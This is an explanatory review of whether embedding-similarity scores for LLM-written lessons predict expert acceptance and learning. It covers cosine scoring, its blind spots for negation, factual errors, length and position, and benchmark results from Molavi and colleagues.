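# Screening LLM output by embedding similarity: do the scores predict expert judgement and learning?

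## Why generated text is scored before use

Screening by embedding similarity checks text written by a large language model (LLM) before anyone relies on it. A program compares each new text with one that experts have approved and scores how similar they are. Texts with low scores are ranked last or discarded. The check costs so little that an organisation can run it on everything a model produces. Researchers have tried it in several fields, including education.

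Suppose a teacher needs a short lesson on Python loops for adult beginners and asks six language models to write one each. The six lessons look tidy, but some may omit something the teacher wanted taught, cover a later topic, or contain an error. The only sure way to find out is to read all six carefully, which takes the time the teacher hoped to save. Using them unread is risky. When Molavi, Moein and colleagues (2025) tested nearly this situation with six models and 22 topics, experts accepted only 125 of the 264 lessons.

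Teachers know that checking generated text takes time. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports surveys of teachers in England from late 2025. Of those who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% had used it to plan lessons. Of the 12% who had never used it, about a third thought it would save no time because someone has to check the output. They may be too pessimistic. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila … reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?* reports a randomised trial of Aila, an AI lesson planner, from the same autumn. Teachers with access to the tool spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, against 3.3 for the others, and their materials were no worse. However, they used it for only around 7% of their lessons, and many reworked its output. Teachers can therefore still save some time after checking, at least with one draft at a time, but six drafts would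 give them six times as much to check.

A scorer is any model that gives a text a number meant to reflect its quality. Screening means using a scorer to decide which generated texts reach a reviewer or a user. Scorers are usually judged against expert labels, which are specialists' verdicts on the texts. In most of what follows, the label is either "accepted" or "rejected".

### Three families of scorer

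*A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for grading generated text into several families. Three of them do more than count shared words and could plausibly replace some of the teacher's reading.

A similarity scorer compares generated texts with a reference text that experts have accepted. An embedding model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and is trained so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If we picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point, the score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, called cosine similarity. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the notation of *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), such a scorer is a function *m*(*x*, *x̂*) that takes a reference *x* and a generated text *x̂*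 and returns one real number. A teacher can use one lesson they already like as the reference, and doesn't have to write a marking scheme or label bad examples. Since the model processes each text separately, a program can store the reference's embedding and reuse it, so scoring a new lesson takes one pass through the model and a little arithmetic.

In another family of methods, developers collect texts that people have rated or compared, then train a model to predict those judgements. The model takes the generated text, often with the request or a reference, and returns a number. COMET, which grades translations, works this way, as do the reward models used to train chatbots. Most of the expense is in paying people for labels before the first score. Running costs can be low. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) cites *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*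 (2026) for the finding that small trained classifiers matched or beat large LLMs at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. That comparison was on sorting texts into fixed categories, which is easier than grading a lesson.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a text. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) explains that it can take in a marking scheme, a pair of texts to compare, a reference, or just the text, and it can return reasons with its score. It needs no training data of its own, and one judge can apply many criteria. In *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons*, Clark, Henkel and colleagues, the team behind Aila, the lesson planner in the trial above, had GPT-4o score 4,985 generated lessons on 24 criteria, including cultural bias and whether the wrong answers in a quiz are close enough to the right one to be a challenge. A single cosine similarity score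 cannot separate these criteria. But a judge's standards may differ from the teacher's. On the quiz criterion, the judge was much harsher than the human evaluator, and the agreement between them (weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.17. Agreement rose to 0.32 after the team added the human evaluators' reasons to the prompt.

Embedding models cost far less to run than LLMs, but the saving matters mainly at high volume. El Assadi and colleagues ran ten LLMs and 26 embedding models through the same 37 tasks. The best of each performed equally well overall, but one pass cost $154 for the LLM and $0.11 for an embedding model of similar quality. At a commercial price for the embeddings, the LLM still cost 338 times as much. The cheapest LLM cost about $3 but did noticeably worse. The two kinds of model also tied on the tasks that measured how similar two texts are, though those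 tasks don't assess the quality of either text. In *FLOWSTEP* (2026), LLM judges graded 350 generated scripts for between $0.07 and $1.41 in total. Cost is therefore a reason to choose embedding similarity over an LLM judge for a platform that scores every draft for every user, but not for a teacher with six lessons.

Lan and colleagues rate agreement with human judgements of quality as weak for similarity scorers, moderate for trained scorers and strong for prompted LLMs, but the figures they collected follow this pattern less neatly. The table gives Spearman correlations between scorers and human ratings, where 1 means that the scorer ranks texts exactly as people do and 0 means no relation.

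| Scorer | Summaries | Translations | Chat replies | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (embedding similarity, token by token) | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| COMET (trained on ratings of translations) | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4 as judge) | 0.51 | not reported | 0.73 | 0.43 |

COMET does best on translation, which it was built for, and very poorly on chat. The GPT-4 judge is far ahead on summaries and chat, but plain similarity beats it on text written from data. A scorer's family is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a new kind of text. None of these columns covers lessons.

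### Ranking and cut-offs

The teacher with six lessons might want a scorer to pick the best one or to decide whether each is good enough to use, which are different tasks. Picking the best only requires ranking the lessons, while judging each one requires someone to set a cut-off, say 0.80, and accept any lesson that scores above it.

In an invented example, six lessons on loops score between 0.82 and 0.90 against a reference that is a clean written explanation. Six equally good lessons on decorators, a harder Python topic, score between 0.68 and 0.78 against the transcript of a rambling video. Even if the scores rank the lessons perfectly within each topic, the cut-off accepts every lesson on loops and rejects every lesson on decorators. Anything that shifts all the scores for one topic up or down makes the cut-off unreliable without changing the ranking.

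Reward models can have the same problem for a different reason. Many are trained on pairs of answers to one request, and the usual training rule depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score for that request leaves the difference unchanged, so the rule doesn't require scores for different requests to share a common scale. *Poolwise* (2026) tests scorers in this harder setting by keeping 30% of the responses from a pool that spans many requests. It compares models trained on pairs with models trained on ratings of single responses.

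Published results can hide how hard it is to choose a cut-off. For tasks where a model judges whether two texts match, El Assadi and colleagues follow the field's convention and choose the best cut-off after seeing the correct answers, an advantage they acknowledge LLMs do not get. A teacher has no such answers and so cannot choose a cut-off this way.

Ranking can't show whether any of the texts are good. If all six lessons are bad, one of them still comes first. Pairwise accuracy, the measure that Molavi and colleagues use, has the same limitation. It is the share of accepted–rejected pairs in which the accepted text ranks higher, with 0.5 as chance. A topic on which experts rejected everything contains no such pairs, so it cannot lower the figure.

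A system may do both jobs. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues describe a system that reviews an AI tutor's feedback before students see it. The system flags weak or false feedback, has the tutor model rewrite it, and picks the most suitable of several candidates. Its reviewer belongs to two of the families, since it is an LLM judge that the team trained further on expert labels.

### Constructive alignment

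An expert's label depends on the question the expert had in mind. For Molavi and colleagues, the question was whether a text is "constructively aligned" with its intended learning outcomes. An intended learning outcome is what a teacher wants learners to know or be able to do after studying. *Constructive alignment*, Karolinska Institutet's guide for university teachers, defines intended learning outcomes in nearly the same words.

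The idea of constructive alignment comes from the educational psychologist John Biggs. In *Enhancing teaching through constructive alignment* (1996), he argued that a course works as a system, so its goals, activities and tests have to fit together. If the tests demand less than the goals do, students learn only to the level of the tests. In *Constructive alignment in university teaching* (2014), Biggs turned this into a method. The teacher writes each outcome around a verb, such as "explain", "apply" or "design", and both the activity and the test must make students do what the verb names. If the outcome is "write a loop that adds up a list of numbers", an aligned lesson has learners write loops, and an aligned test gives them a list and requires them to write a loop for it, rather than answer a multiple-choice question on the definition of a loop.

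Some evidence suggests that alignment helps. The 1996 article cites earlier work in which matching tests to the curriculum produced effects up to four times larger than unaligned teaching did. The 2014 article collects studies of redesigned courses. Several found higher marks, but many of the favourable reports rest on the opinions of the people who redesigned the courses. The higher marks probably overstate the benefit a little too, because a test that matches the teaching will measure more of what the teaching achieved, even if students learned no more than before.

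Molavi and colleagues gave their experts narrower criteria. A text passed if it covered all the intended outcomes and introduced no irrelevant topics, and a generated lesson also had to be free of errors. These criteria are sensible, but Biggs set out his idea in opposition to teaching that starts from the content a teacher has to "cover", and he held that what students do matters more than what the teacher presents. Two lessons on loops can cover the same points while only one of them makes the reader write a loop. A score that matched these expert labels perfectly would mostly measure coverage and accuracy.

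### From score to expert, and from score to learner

Learner performance is a test score after study. Learning gain is the change in that score from before study to after it. A learner who goes from 7 out of 10 to 8 has performed better than one who goes from 2 to 6, but has gained less. The two terms are easy to confuse. Molavi and colleagues write of "learning gains", but they asked only one question after study and gave no test before it. If an experimenter assigns learners to different texts at random, the groups should start out roughly level, so the difference in their average performance can be used to estimate the difference in their average gain, but not how much anyone learned.

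Screening lessons by a score makes sense only if experts tend to accept the higher-scoring texts and people learn more from studying them. Nearly all research on scorers tests the first condition. Lan and colleagues treat agreement with expert judgement as the meaning of reliability for an automatic grader, and *LLM as a Meta-Judge* also uses human judgement as the gold standard. Testing the second condition requires learners, a test and a comparison group, which is slow and expensive, and far fewer researchers attempt it.

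A similarity score can agree with expert judgement and still fail to predict learning. Suppose a teacher wants beginners to understand `for` and `while` loops and to be able to write a simple one. Lesson A explains both kinds correctly, in dense paragraphs that share much of the reference text's vocabulary. Lesson B leaves out `while` loops but walks the reader through three small exercises. Lesson A gets the higher cosine similarity, and the expert also prefers it, rightly rejecting B because it misses an outcome. But if each lesson were given to fifty beginners for ten minutes, and all of them were then asked to write a loop that adds up a list, perhaps 20 readers of A and 30 readers of B would manage it. The results can differ because the expert judges what is on the page, while the test measures what beginners can do after reading it. A question on `while` loops might well have reversed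 the test result.

A score that correlates with expert judgement may not correlate with learning, even if expert judgement does. If the score correlates with expert judgement at 0.6, and expert judgement correlates with learning at 0.6, the correlation between score and learning can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. This range is *ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)), where *a* and *b* are the two known correlations. It is entirely above zero only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1, so if the two correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.71. Only one of the eleven correlations in the table above is that high.

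## How the similarity score is computed and what it misses

Ranking six lessons by their similarity to a reference text requires an embedding model and a few lines of arithmetic. The steps below follow the procedure of Molavi and colleagues, which is close to the simplest form of the method.

### From texts to a ranking

The program's reference is the transcript of a teaching video that experts had accepted. Molavi and colleagues used this because teachers don't always have a written list of their intended learning outcomes, which would be the obvious choice. A transcript also contains things that nobody intended as outcomes, such as the presenter's greetings and favourite examples, and a lesson can score slightly higher by resembling those too. The generated lessons followed outcomes that the experts had written down from one accepted video, but the program compared the lessons with an accepted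 video drawn at random. If that was a different video, the scores measured closeness to a video that the lessons didn't follow.

Long texts then have to be split. An embedding model reads only up to a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and ignores the rest, so a long transcript goes in as several segments. The model turns each segment into an embedding, and the program averages these number by number. For a text with *k* segments and embeddings **e**₁ to **e**ₖ, the average is

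**v** = (**e**₁ + **e**₂ + … + **e**ₖ) / *k*

A short lesson may fit into one segment, in which case **v** is simply its embedding. If **v** belongs to the lesson and **w** to the reference, the score is their cosine similarity:

score = (**v** · **w**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**w**‖)

To compute the similarity score, the program multiplies the two embedding vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Because of this division, the score depends only on the vectors' directions. The program then sorts the lessons by score.

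Averaging the segment embeddings discards a lot of information. If every segment's embedding has length 1, as is common, **v** · **w** is the average similarity across all pairings of a lesson segment with a reference segment. The method doesn't check whether each part of the reference has a counterpart in the lesson. Reordering the segments doesn't change the score, and a leftover segment of fifty words counts as much as a full one.

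### What embedding models learn to treat as similar

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current Google model. For text, a neural network of 24 layers gives each token a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The model averages these lists over the whole text, converts the result to 768 numbers and scales it to length 1. The model therefore does some averaging before the program averages any segments.

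Most embedding models learn by contrastive training. Each training example pairs a query with a passage that belongs with it, such as a question with its answer, and sets them against passages that don't belong. In its basic form, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ)) ]

Here *s*⁺ is the cosine between the query and the right passage, each *s*⁻ is the cosine between the query and a wrong one, and τ is a small constant that sets how much a given difference counts. Training pulls matching texts together and pushes the others apart. Many of the wrong passages are the right passages for other queries in the same batch. These are usually about something else, so a model can reject them by recognising the subject. Developers therefore add "hard negatives", which are passages that look right but aren't. EmbeddingGemma 2 is also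 trained to imitate a larger model, Gemini Embedding 2, with a penalty for any distance between their embeddings. In every case, the training examples determine how far a given difference between texts moves an embedding.

Developers compare these models on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large collection of search, sorting and similarity tasks. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that its Harrier model ranked first on the multilingual version. The model card for *harrier-oss-v1* lists an embedding of 5,376 numbers for the largest version and a limit of 32,768 tokens, enough for a long lecture in one piece. A vendor's guide, Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard* (2026), still had Harrier in the lead in October and put Qwen3-Embedding-8B among the top open models for English. Small differences in rank mean little. *MTEB-BR* (2026) compares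 93 models on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, and only about 3% of adjacent pairs in the ranking differ clearly. No one model leads on every kind of task, a finding from the original benchmark that *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) cites. The models that Molavi and colleagues tested are older than these leaders.

### A worked example

For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the first measuring how much a text is about `for` loops and the second how much it is about `while` loops. The reference transcript has one segment on each, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). A lesson only on `for` loops has the embedding (1, 0). Its dot product with the average is 0.5, and dividing that by the length of (0.5, 0.5) gives a score of about 0.71.

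| Lesson | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Covers both kinds of loop equally | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Three-quarters on `for`, one quarter on `while` | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.89 |
| Covers only `for` | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Covers both equally, but gets the rule for `while` backwards | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 |

In the last lesson, beginners read that a `while` loop runs until its condition becomes true, but it actually runs as long as the condition is true. This mistake changes neither number. A real embedding has hundreds of other numbers, and the mistake could change some of them, so the real score would be slightly below 1.

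Irrelevant material does lower the score. If a lesson gives equal space to `for` loops, `while` loops and file handling, its embedding needs a third number for file handling, and the score drops to 0.82. That is still well above the 0.71 for the lesson that leaves out `while` loops, though experts using Molavi and colleagues' criteria would reject both lessons.

### Text length

Longer texts can score as more similar whatever they are about. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, then used three models to measure the average cosine between different comments at each length. With DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which is trained to compare sentences,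 it rose more, from 0.452 to 0.612. With MPNet, which is also trained for similarity, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

The effect was large enough to create a false finding. An earlier study by Liu concluded that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real change in what people wrote, and still found 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals.

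Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, tested whether text length affects embedding similarity. A language model wrote short and long paraphrases of 490 paragraphs, and Foland checked whether any single number in their embeddings, produced by the small model MiniLM, rose or fell with length. No correlation exceeded 0.45 in size and most were much weaker, so Foland concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift the cosine similarity much. The test is limited evidence for this, because many small correlations across hundreds of numbers can add up. Similarity also fell when a paraphrase was much longer or shorter than its original, and the test could not separate the effect of length from that of lost meaning.

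The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. MiniLM, like MPNet, gives unrelated texts a cosine close to 0, and Liu and Shu found little length effect for MPNet either. The effect seems to depend on both the model and the texts, since BGE's scores barely changed with length on answers from Stack Exchange forums. Liu and Shu compared texts of equal length with one another, whereas a screening program compares lessons of various lengths with one fixed reference. Neither study tested the Voyage model that Molavi and colleagues used to rank generated lessons.

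Cutting a comment short also removes some of what it says, so Liu and Shu's test can't fully separate length from content. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by lengthening sentences in different ways. They repeated them up to ten times, added the sentences that followed, or added random sentences from the same collection. Repetition adds length but no content, and with BGE on scientific abstracts it drew the embeddings together only slowly. Adding random sentences drew them together about three times as much. For a typical text, the variety of its content probably matters more than its word count.

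### Averaging over mixed content

Gao and colleagues also proved how much an average loses. Take *k* sentence embeddings of length 1. Let *D* be the average cosine distance between pairs of them, where cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. The average distance between the sentences and their combined embedding is then

1 − √(1 − *D*(*k* − 1)/*k*)

The more the sentences differ, the less the combined embedding resembles any one of them. In the worked example, the two segments are at right angles, so *k* = 2 and *D* = 1, and the formula gives 0.29, the gap between a perfect score and the 0.71 of the lesson that covered only one subject. With ten unrelated segments, the gap is 0.68, so a lesson that matched one of them perfectly would score 0.32.

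The formula is exact when a program averages embeddings, as Molavi and colleagues' program does with segments. The computation is more complicated when a model processes a whole text at once, but the pattern roughly holds. When Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences into one text and embedded it with BGE, more varied sentences tended to be farther from the combined text, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

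Omitting a subject lowers the score less when the reference covers more subjects. Suppose a reference covers *k* unrelated subjects equally, and a lesson covers *m* of them equally and nothing else. By the same arithmetic, the lesson's score is √(*m*/*k*). Leaving out one subject of two gives 0.71, but leaving out one of ten gives 0.95. An expert who requires every outcome would reject both lessons. The subjects in a real lesson are also related, so omitting one lowers the score even less. If the embeddings for the two kinds of loop had a cosine of 0.6 with each other, rather than 0, the lesson on `for` loops alone would score 0.89.

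Averaging can also hide whether a text explains a subject or only mentions it. If a text names both kinds of loop in every sentence but explains neither, its embedding may point in nearly the same direction as that of a text with a careful section on each.

### Position in the text

The start of a text often affects the similarity score more than the rest. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted meaningless filler at the beginning, middle or end of documents and compared each altered document with its original. Filler at the start lowered the cosine similarity by up to 12.3% more than filler at the end. The size of the effect depended on how a model represents word order. When the filler amounted to a fifth of the text, the cosine similarity for one group of models was 0.82 with filler at the start and 0.97 with filler at the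 end. For another group, it was 0.98 and nearly 1.

Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences and repeated the tests to check whether the result arose only because writers tend to put important things first. Whichever sentence came first still tended to carry more weight. They suspect this happens because developers cut off the ends of long training texts, so models train on more beginnings than endings. The link between a sentence's position and its weight was weak on average, with correlations between −0.08 and −0.13, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

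Because of this bias, a long, chatty introduction could lower a lesson's similarity score more than an equally long digression near the end. When the model reads a short lesson in one piece, the bias is concentrated on the lesson's opening. Splitting a transcript into segments spreads the bias out, because every segment has its own beginning.

More important for coverage, they also found that removing half of a document's sentences from the middle left a median similarity of 95% to the full document. A lesson cut this way would almost certainly be missing an intended outcome, but its score might barely change.

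### Negation

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all of its words in place. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared sentences with their negated versions and with other sentences whose similarity people had rated. For a sentence about how polar bear DNA might help to fight obesity, one widely used model gave a similarity score of 0.82 to a close paraphrase and 0.94 to a version that said the opposite.

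Across eight models, a sentence scored closer to its own negation than to an unrelated sentence in 99% of cases, which is defensible because a sentence and its negation share a subject. But the negation also scored closer than a sentence people had rated as roughly equivalent in about half of comparisons, and closer than a near-paraphrase in nearly a quarter. In a harder test, which combined negation with opposites, the eight models picked the right paraphrase from three options 59% of the time, against 33% by chance. A newer, larger model built on an LLM scored 82%, but two others of that type did about as well as the eight or slightly worse.

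Further training can make the score more sensitive to negation, but it can also make the model worse at other tasks. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, report that MPNet gave the sentences "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" a cosine of 0.81. It gave 0.78 to the first sentence and one that said there was no doubt about global warming. After further training on negated and hedged sentences, the first pair's cosine fell to 0.39 and the second's rose to 0.85. On a search test with pairs of queries that differ only in a negation, the model ranked both documents correctly for 41% of pairs, up from 8%. Its score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

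Cao's remedy takes less computation because it leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the numbers in the embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations. Training on only 200 examples raised accuracy on the harder test from 59% to 74%. A program could use these weights for tasks where negation matters and the ordinary embedding for the rest.

Most of these tests use single sentences. In a lesson of several hundred words, one reversed rule is a small part of the text, so averaging probably makes its effect on the score even smaller.

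### Wrong facts and wrong relations

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested whether embeddings respond to facts or to wording. A language model produced two versions of each of about 83,000 short passages. One kept every fact but changed the style. The other was a near-copy with one fact or logical step changed, such as "magnesium" to "beryllium" in a study of a metal surface. For 99.58% of the 8,327 passages held back for testing, a small embedding model placed the false copy closer to the original than the rewrite that kept the facts.

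The test favours the false copies somewhat. They averaged 116 words, almost exactly the length of the originals, while the rewrites averaged 574, and nobody checked all the generated texts for accidental errors. But the false copies still scored 0.12 higher on average in the quarter of cases where the rewrites had grown least. The averages are perhaps more informative than the ranking. One wrong fact lowered the cosine by about 0.008, while a faithful but wordier rewrite lowered it by 0.17, so a lesson's score can drop far more when it explains something differently than when it explains it wrongly.

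Errors are especially hard to catch when a text names the right things but gets the relations between them wrong. A lesson that says `break` skips to the next round of a loop and `continue` ends the loop has swapped the two rules, but it contains every term that a correct lesson would. Adeola describes a similar case, a news summary in which the footballer Filipe Luis said he didn't think he was a player for Atletico Madrid. In the article, he wanted to stay at Chelsea while Atletico considered bringing him back. Experts gave the summary 2 out of 5 for factual consistency, but its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the article's. Adeola chose this example because two models disagreed about it, so it shows that the error occurs, but not how often.

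Similarity can catch cruder changes if the reference is precise. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite pairs of sentences from US federal regulations, either faithfully or with a substantial change of meaning. They compared each pair with the closest match in the full set of regulations. When allowed to leave half of the cases undecided, plain cosine similarity missed a quarter of the altered pairs among the cases it decided, but raised almost no false alarms. A newer method, which measured how the embedding changes from one sentence to the next, missed 1.4%. The two methods did about equally well on real wrong answers from a language model. This kind of check needs a reference sentence for every claim, which is much more than one accepted video provides.

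### Embeddings that respond to facts

Adeola also tried to fix this by training the same small model on 66,610 of these sets of three, using the contrastive loss described above with the false copy as a hard negative. Training raised the faithful rewrite's score relative to the false copy's in 98.5% of the test cases, and the average gap went from −0.165 to +0.033. But the new model, FOF-80M, scored the faithful rewrite higher than the false copy only 29% of the time. The average was positive because a minority of cases had large gaps in favor of the faithful rewrite.

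The training also made the model worse at other things:

- It penalises omissions. Experts gave one football summary full marks for consistency, but its cosine with the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 because it left out details.
- Shared names can outweigh false claims. Another summary combined the right people from an article about Liverpool with invented claims about drug use. The original model gave it 0.41 and the new one 0.89.
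- Most scores bunch together near the top. For pairs of sentences that contradict each other, the average cosine rose from 0.30 to 0.80, and for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, it rose from 0.52 to 0.89.

The penalty for omissions might help when a lesson leaves out an intended outcome. But a brief lesson should leave out most of what a presenter says in a video, and the model cannot distinguish the details the teacher cares about from the rest. On 1,600 news summaries, the original model's cosine correlated at 0.21 with experts' ratings of factual consistency and at 0.41 with their ratings of relevance. After the training, these correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.12. Adeola presents the model as a research tool rather than a general measure of accuracy.

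### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

A cosine of 0.8 can indicate a close match with one model and a pair less similar than the average random pair with another. In Liu and Shu's data, random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.92 with DeBERTa, 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with MPNet. Cao also found that, for sentence pairs people rated as unrelated, most models gave values between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 models gave values between 0.6 and 1.

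The contrastive loss explains much of this. Like the usual training rule for reward models, it depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't require unrelated texts to score 0. The constant τ affects how far apart the scores must be, and developers choose different values for it. Some now try to fix the scale. EmbeddingGemma 2's training adds a term that pushes random pairs of texts towards right angles and penalties that help calibrate the scores for tasks with a cut-off. This should make its scores easier to interpret, but it can't make them comparable with other models' scores.

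The best cut-off changes with the material, even when the embedding model stays the same. Kersting and colleagues needed a cosine of about 0.80 to separate supported from unsupported answers about federal regulations. They needed 0.58 for pairs of sentences and 0.51 for whole books to separate familiar from new writing in a library of old books. The whole-book cut-off fell in a gap of only 0.001 between the scores of two titles. Anyone who changes the embedding model or the subject therefore has to find a new cut-off from labelled examples.

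### Lessons that answer the same request

Several of these problems disappear when a program only ranks lessons written for one request, because anything that raises or lowers all six scores equally leaves their order unchanged. The reference's length doesn't affect the ranking either, since the formula divides every score by the same ‖**w**‖. The transcript's content still does, because its digressions change the direction of **w** and favour any lesson that shares them.

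Length matters less if the lessons are about equally long. Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers had received an idea from an AI. Stories by those writers were 10–17% longer and more alike. The extra similarity appeared with all three embedding models, and with DeBERTa it was smaller but still present after allowing for length. Language models can differ by much more than 17% in how much they write, so a screening team should check whether its ranking mostly follows word count. If it does, length could also explain why learners do better with higher-ranked lessons. The position of content can matter too, such as when one model opens with a paragraph of encouragement and another starts with code.

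Factual errors remain a problem, and may become a bigger one. Embeddings are best at telling subjects apart, but all six lessons are on the same subject, so the ranking depends on smaller differences. Some of these are useful, such as a missing outcome or an irrelevant section, but others are only differences of style. Adeola's original model gave texts with the same content in different styles an average cosine of 0.79. One wrong fact lowered the score by 0.008, which would rarely change the order when style has such a large effect.

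How much this harms a ranking depends on why experts reject lessons. Molavi and colleagues suspect that the language models left out some of the intended outcomes, but they don't count the rejections by cause. If omissions caused most rejections, a similarity score could agree well with the experts even if it hardly responded to errors.

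## How often the ranking agrees with teachers

Molavi and colleagues compared similarity rankings with experts' judgements twice, first on YouTube videos and then on lessons written by language models. *Embedding-Based Rankings of Educational Resources based on Learning Outcome Alignment* (Molavi Hajiagha, Moein and colleagues, 2026), the version published at LAK 2026, gives the same figures as the 2025 preprint. Both tests use pairwise accuracy, which can give odd results on short lists.

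### Pairwise accuracy

Suppose experts accept three of six lessons on a topic, and the ranking from most to least similar is A R A A R R, where A is an accepted lesson and R a rejected one. Three accepted and three rejected lessons make nine accepted–rejected pairs. The A in first place ranks above all three rejected lessons, so three pairs are correct. The As in third and fourth place each rank above the last two Rs, which adds four more. The ranking scores 7 of 9, or 0.78. With *a* accepted and *r* rejected texts, the formula is

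pairwise accuracy = (pairs in which the accepted text ranks higher) / (*a* × *r*)

Within one topic, the share of correct pairs equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. The curve starts at the bottom left corner of a square with sides of length 1. As we go down the ranking, each accepted lesson moves the curve up by 1/*a*, and each rejected lesson moves it right by 1/*r*. Each move right adds a strip under the curve, whose height is the share of accepted lessons already passed. For A R A A R R, the three strips have areas of 1/9, 3/9 and 3/9, which add up to 7/9. The area of each strip is the number of accepted lessons ranked above one rejected lesson, divided by the total number of pairs, so the strips add up to the share of correct pairs. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) interpret the area the same way in *EduPanel*, a study of an LLM judge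 for teaching videos. They planted errors in the judge's scores, and an area of 0.77 meant that experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score 77% of the time.

The two are equal only within a topic. Pooling lessons from many topics would also compare accepted lessons on decorators with rejected lessons on loops, so the pooled area could be much lower than the average area within topics.

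Rankings with the same accuracy can also differ in how useful they are:

| Ranking | Correct pairs | Accuracy | Lesson in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A R A A R R | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | accepted |
| A A R R R A | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | accepted |
| R A A A R R | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | rejected |
| R A R R R R | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | rejected |

The second and third rankings both score 6 of 9, but a teacher who uses only the top lesson gets a good one from the second and a bad one from the third. The last row has the highest accuracy, even though its ranking puts the only acceptable lesson second. An average accuracy of about 0.8 is therefore not the chance that the top lesson is acceptable.

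### The video benchmark

Molavi and colleagues chose 53 topics in eight subjects, four technical (Python, machine learning, prompt engineering and the typesetting system LaTeX) and four non-technical (first aid, mental health, time management and agile project management). They searched YouTube for each topic's title and collected up to 20 of the top results, keeping only videos in English with subtitles. Two experts per topic, each with at least five years of relevant teaching experience, accepted the videos that covered all the intended outcomes and kept to the topic, and rejected the rest.

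At each step, the program took one accepted video's transcript as the reference and ranked the topic's other videos against it. The benchmark therefore tests whether accepted videos resemble one another more than they resemble rejected ones. If two good videos teach the same outcomes in very different ways, one can get a lower score when the other is the reference.

The table gives the results for eight embedding models and for YouTube's own search order. The last two columns show precision, the share of the top three or top five videos that the experts had accepted.

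| Ranking | Pairwise accuracy | Standard deviation | Precision, top 3 | Precision, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage (voyage-large-2-instruct) | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Google Gemini 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| BGE small | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
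| BGE large | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| DistilBERT | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| YouTube's order | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

With Voyage, the accepted video ranked higher in about four pairs out of five. DistilBERT, an older language model not trained to compare texts, barely beat YouTube. A larger model isn't always better, since BGE small did better than BGE large.

Accuracy varied a lot from topic to topic. Voyage's standard deviation was 0.14, so if its results are roughly normally distributed, about one topic in six scored below 0.65. The average is much more certain, with a standard error of about 0.02 over 53 topics. A platform that ranks videos on hundreds of similar topics could expect an average close to 0.79, but a teacher with one topic could easily get 0.65 or 0.93.

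Molavi and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks the nine methods within each topic, to check whether some methods ranked higher more consistently than chance would explain. They did (χ² = 142.65 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no consistency across topics in the order of the methods) to 1 (the same order in every topic), was 0.34. In follow-up comparisons corrected for the number of methods, Voyage was significantly better than every other method except Gemini. Voyage therefore does better than most of the others on average, but with a W of 0.34, another model will often do better on a particular topic.

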